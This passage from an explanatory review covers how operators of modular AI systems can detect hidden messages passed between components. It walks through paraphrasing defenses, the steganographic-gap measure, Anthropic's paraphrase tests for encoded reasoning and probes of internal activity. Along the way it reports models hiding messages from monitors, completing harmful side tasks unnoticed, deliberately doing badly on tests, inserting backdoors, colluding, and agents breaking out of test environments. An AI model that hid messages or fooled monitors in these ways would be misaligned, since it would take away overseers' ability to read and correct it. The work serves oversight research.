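Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a more structured form of rewriting in a travel-planning system by Abdelnabi and colleagues. One part of the system converts free-form requests into a fixed protocol for the task, another withholds any user data the task doesn't need, and a third checks proposed actions. Together they cut leaks of private data from 70% to under 2%, and the assistant could still handle complex requests. The test covered ordinary leaks and attacks by outside parties, not hidden codes,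 but it suggests that a system can replace free text with a task-specific format and still do its work. If the protocol allows only fixed options, rewriting a message amounts to filling in a form, and the operator can calculate the maximum payload.

However, a task with a narrow subject can still leave the sender a great deal of choice. Programming is one kind of task, yet rewriting did far more damage in ChatDev than in the tests on single answers. The subject's narrowness matters less than whether the receiver can still use the message after the paraphraser has reduced it to a standard form.

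## Whether hidden messages can be detected by their effects

Rewriting can damage the components' work, so an operator would like to rewrite only the links that carry hidden messages. A monitor that flags odd-looking text can miss these links because hidden content can look normal. Many of the updates that carried a secret between copies of GPT-5.6 Sol gave the monitor no reason to flag them, and a perfectly secure message leaves no statistical trace in the text.

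Strange text can also be harmless. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* reproduces a passage of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 model that uses words in a peculiar way. Anwar and colleagues can't tell whether the model was hiding something. Comparing the text with ordinary examples doesn't settle such cases, because the model's own examples may also contain hidden messages. Another model's examples may not help either, since normal reasoning varies a lot between models and training methods.

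Anwar and colleagues propose testing how much a message helps its reader. A hidden payload is useful only if the receiver acts on it, so the operator can give the same message to the receiver and to a trusted reader that is about as able but doesn't know the code. If the message helps the receiver more, it probably contains something the trusted reader can't use.

### The steganographic gap

The operator first needs a question with a known answer. In the billing example, the operator might know which of the coder's changes contain a flaw and ask the reviewer to pick them out, first without the coder's reports and then with them. The improvement is the reviewer's gain, I_rec. The trusted reader does the same test, and its improvement is I_sen:

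I_rec = U_rec(with message) − U_rec(without message)

I_sen = U_sen(with message) − U_sen(without message)

Here U is the best average score that each reader can achieve. The steganographic gap is

I_rec − I_sen

and its normalised form is

1 − I_sen / I_rec

An honest, helpful report should improve both readers' scores by about the same amount, so the gap should be near zero. If I_rec is positive and larger than I_sen, the normalised gap is the share of the message's usefulness that the trusted reader can't access.

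One of the paper's tests used the coin-flip task from Skaf and colleagues. The receiver had learned to write its reasoning with four codewords in place of "heads" and "tails", and the trusted reader had learned only two of them. The reasoning raised the receiver's accuracy by 0.52 and the trusted reader's by 0.37. The gap is 0.15, and the normalised gap is 1 − 0.37/0.52 = 0.29, which means the trusted reader missed 29% of the accuracy gain that the receiver got from the reasoning.

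The gap can be misleading in either direction unless the two readers are equally capable. When Anwar and colleagues put a small share of a text into a simple cipher, a trusted reader with 3 billion parameters gained more from the text than the 14-billion-parameter receiver did, because it started out worse at the task. The gap was therefore negative even though part of the text was in code. A weak reader can also cause a false alarm if it can't follow a difficult argument with no hidden content. The researchers suggest comparing several trusted readers of different abilities, since a gap that persists with the most capable one is harder to attribute to a lack of skill.

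A copy of the receiver would be an equally capable trusted reader, but it might share the code, and then the gap would be zero even though no person could read the message. One experiment, in which the receiver was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, gives a hint of this: trusted readers based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5. The researchers suggest that models from one family may have similar tendencies, or that the newer models' guardrails may have limited their performance. An operator would benefit from including readers from other developers.

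### Codewords, extra computation and a trained paraphraser

For the coin task, Anwar and colleagues trained three models, with zero, two and four codewords, and tried each as receiver and as trusted reader. The normalised gap was about zero when the same model filled both roles. It was 0.92 when the receiver had four codewords and the trusted reader had none, 0.70 when the receiver had two and the trusted reader none, and 0.29 when the receiver had four and the trusted reader two. The trusted reader lacked two codewords in both of the last two pairings, so the number of codewords a reader lacks is a poor guide to how much it will miss.

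In a more realistic test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of reasoning in cipher. The model had to solve a programming problem while adding a backdoor that only a secret input would trigger, and the readers had to recover that input from the model's reasoning. For every trusted reader, the gap grew with the amount of fine-tuning.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the question chosen. A cipher that left numbers readable produced almost no gap when the question was about the answer to a problem, because the numbers were enough. With the same texts, the gap was much larger when the question was whether the writer had mentioned being tested. An operator who tests only whether the reviewer can find flaws could therefore miss a coder that is passing on customers' data. Anwar and colleagues recommend a set of tests aimed at specific threats, and they leave to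 future work methods that don't require choosing a question.

The gap shrank as the researchers made the trusted reader reason for longer about text that used two codewords. The reader also more often worked out explicitly what the codewords meant. A monitor with little time per message may therefore miss codes that it could break with more time.

They also trained a paraphraser to reduce the gap, penalizing it whenever its rewrite changed the receiver's answer. It nearly eliminated the gap by making the text more useful to the trusted reader while leaving it just as useful to the receiver. A paraphraser that wasn't trained to reduce the gap didn't achieve this. In effect, the successful paraphraser translated the code into plain language. A monitor can then read the payload, but the payload still reaches the receiver, so in the billing system someone would have to read the translation before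 the reviewer acted on it.

A final experiment shows that a zero gap doesn't rule out a covert channel. The researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, using a negative tone for applicants of one nationality and a positive tone for another, with a penalty for naming the nationality. The trained model and the untrained base model both predicted the lender's decision from these summaries with 88% accuracy. The tone was a covert channel in the wide sense, but any capable reader could use it, so it wasn't steganography by this measure. According to Anwar and colleagues, an earlier study of the same task found that much longer training turned the open signal into a private one. A link that passes the test may therefore fail it after further training.

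In all these experiments the researchers either simulated the code or deliberately trained it in, because current models have only early skills of this kind. However, the study of Sol pairs allows a similar calculation for a code that nobody designed. On the updates that even a strict monitor had no grounds to reject, the receiver was right 96% of the time with its history and 28% without it. If either version would have scored 25% with no update, the gain is about 0.71 with the history and 0.03 without it, and the normalised gap is 0.96. The comparison would have clearly exposed that channel, but the researchers already knew what the secret was, and an operator would have to guess.

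### Whether a modular system meets the conditions

The method works only under three conditions. First, the operator has to be able to intercept a message and replay it to both readers, which is easy in a modular system that communicates in text. The operator also has to save everything the reviewer had available when the report arrived, including its history and any shared files. A Sol receiver without its history could barely read its partner's messages, so an operator who tested a fresh copy of an experienced reviewer would find no gap. Resetting the reviewer before each job leaves little to save.

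The operator also has to observe the receiver's response without letting it take effect. This is easy when the receiver is a reviewer that only outputs a verdict. A coder or planner with tools has to run in an isolated copy of its working environment, and the Hugging Face incident showed that capable agents can break out of a test environment meant to contain them.

Finally, the payload has to affect the receiver's behaviour during the test. A signal to approve a change has an immediate effect, but the test would miss a hint that the coder stores in the project's notes and uses a month later. Anwar and colleagues regard this kind of delay as the main security weakness of their method. Clearing the notes between jobs would limit the delay.

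Even under these conditions, a receiver that recognises the test could deliberately do badly. Ignoring the message would look suspicious, so to avoid detection it would have to do about as well as the trusted reader. The operator can make this harder by using several trusted readers and keeping their identities secret. A poor prompt can also make a model seem less capable than it is, even if the model isn't holding back. This produces a false alarm if the model is the trusted reader and hides a real code if it is the receiver. Narrow components are less likely to recognise a test, but they may also be bad at answering an unfamiliar question about a report, so the operator should base the test on the component's normal task.

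### Anthropic's check for encoded reasoning

Anthropic uses another method to check a single model's reasoning for hidden codes. Fabien Roger, who co-wrote the 2023 study of paraphrasing, introduced it in Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He collected 10,000 correct pieces of mathematical reasoning from an early version of the model and had another Claude model paraphrase them. He fine-tuned one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the reasoning relied on a code in its wording, the second copy should have scored lower, but the two scored almost the same. In a related test, a weaker base model trained to count to 3,000 before answering did poorly, so the reasoning did more than give the model extra time to compute.

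Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports a similar result for a much more capable model. The researchers used 9,000 mathematical transcripts from a version saved after most of the reinforcement learning, and the original and paraphrased reasoning again led to very similar scores. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information the model draws from its mathematical reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues reviewed the field that month, Anthropic was the only frontier developer to have publicly reported a test for encoded reasoning.

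Their main objection is that neither outcome is easy to interpret. Equal scores could mean there was no code, the code survived paraphrasing, or the base model couldn't learn the code from a few thousand examples. Unequal scores could mean the paraphraser dropped legitimate steps or wrote text that is harder to learn from. The steganographic gap avoids these problems because both readers see the original message, but it depends on a good trusted reader.

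Commenters on the 2025 study raised the first problem too. If a paraphraser always turned numbered lists into bulleted ones, a code based on the type of list would survive in a new form. Roger replied that the paraphrases seemed to standardise or randomise much of the style. He guessed that they broke at least a fifth of any link between style and reasoning. If so, encoded reasoning contributed at most about 7 percentage points of accuracy, compared with more than 50 for written reasoning as a whole. He acknowledged that this argument was rough. He was more worried about codes based on meaning, which paraphrasing would leave in place, though he guessed that current models made little use of them.

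Another commenter doubted that mathematics gives a model any reason to hide its reasoning. This doubt matters more for modular systems, where the pressure to hide something would come from a shared score or a rule against stating it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a possible source of such pressure in Mythos Preview. A technical error exposed about 8% of the model's written reasoning to the system that calculates its training rewards, so training could have favoured reasoning that looked good. The check on mathematical transcripts found no sign of a code, but it didn't cover the tasks where a model would have the most reason to hide something.

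A model can also evade a monitor without encoding its reasoning. In tests where Anthropic told models to complete a harmful side task unnoticed, Mythos Preview succeeded in roughly 4–5% of attempts under realistic conditions, mainly because it didn't mention the side task in its reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no section on encoded reasoning. It ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing covert tasks, which the company treats as "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor.

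### Slow and rare signals

Some hidden channels may carry too little information to be detected from outside. In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Ghanem (2026) considers agents that belong to different companies and a monitor that can see only their messages, tool calls and timing. He uses capacity theory to argue that below some payload rate, the monitor does no better than chance. His figures are placeholders for an experiment he has yet to run, so they give no evidence of what that rate is.

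Slow channels are hard to detect because they barely change how often a pattern appears. Suppose the coder mentions the tests last in 10% of its ordinary reports, and also does so as a signal in one report in a thousand. The overall share rises only to 10.09%. A monitor that counted clause orders would need about 1.2 million reports to tell whether the signal was present, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing it. Collecting that many would take 33 years at 100 reports a day. Halving the signal's frequency would roughly quadruple the number of reports needed.

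Testing by effects is less sensitive to the size of the payload, because the gap depends on how much the information changes a decision. One bit that determines whether the reviewer approves a change can produce a large gap. The operator can also replay the same report many times, which Ghanem's monitor can't do with another company's agents. But the operator still has to test a report that contains the signal. If a signal occurs once in a thousand reports, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would take about 3,000 reports. Testing every report on a change that affects payments would be better.

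Some evidence suggests that models are bad at deliberately doing something only rarely. Anthropic asked three Claude models to take a harmless action in 1% of coding tasks. Without an explicit source of randomness or a suggested method, none of them took it even once in 4,000 attempts. This is not very reassuring in the billing example, because the coder wouldn't need to choose occasions at random. It would have a reason to signal only when it had a harmful change to get through.

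### Looking inside the components

An operator who runs a component on their own machines can also record the numbers it computes as it reads a message. This could help when behavioural tests fail, because a reviewer that deliberately does badly in a test, or stores a hint for later, may still have to represent the hidden information internally. Drexler's proposal to train a separate network as a detector would apply to these recordings.

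Researchers have begun to use internal activity to look for collusion in groups of agents. The best-known example in Ghanem's review is the work behind NARCBench, a collusion-detection benchmark. He describes the results as strong but rules the method out for his own setting, because one company can't inspect the internal activity of another's models. Developers already inspect single models this way. Anthropic, for instance, examined Mythos Preview's internal activity for signs of test awareness when its output didn't mention being tested.

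The operator's choice of what to look for matters as much as access. A detector trained to recognise deceit would probably miss a code like CycleGAN's, because networks that only translate images have no concept of deceit. A safer approach might be to repeat the gap test on internal activity. The operator would choose a fact that the coder has and the reviewer should not, then measure how well a detector can predict it from the reviewer's internal activity after the reviewer reads the coder's report. If the detector predicts the fact much better from the reviewer's activity than from a trusted reader's, the report probably carries the fact, whether or not the reviewer acts on it. None of these studies tested this method between components, and a very capable model might also learn to disguise its internal activity.

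The practical obstacle is getting access to a model's internal numbers. Most of the teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* used closed models, whose developers do not normally let customers see those numbers. Operators of systems built from small open models can inspect every part. But using only open models can conflict with the advice to use models from different developers. Each model needs its own detector, and if some developers offer only closed models, any of their models added for variety will be ones that nobody outside those companies can inspect.
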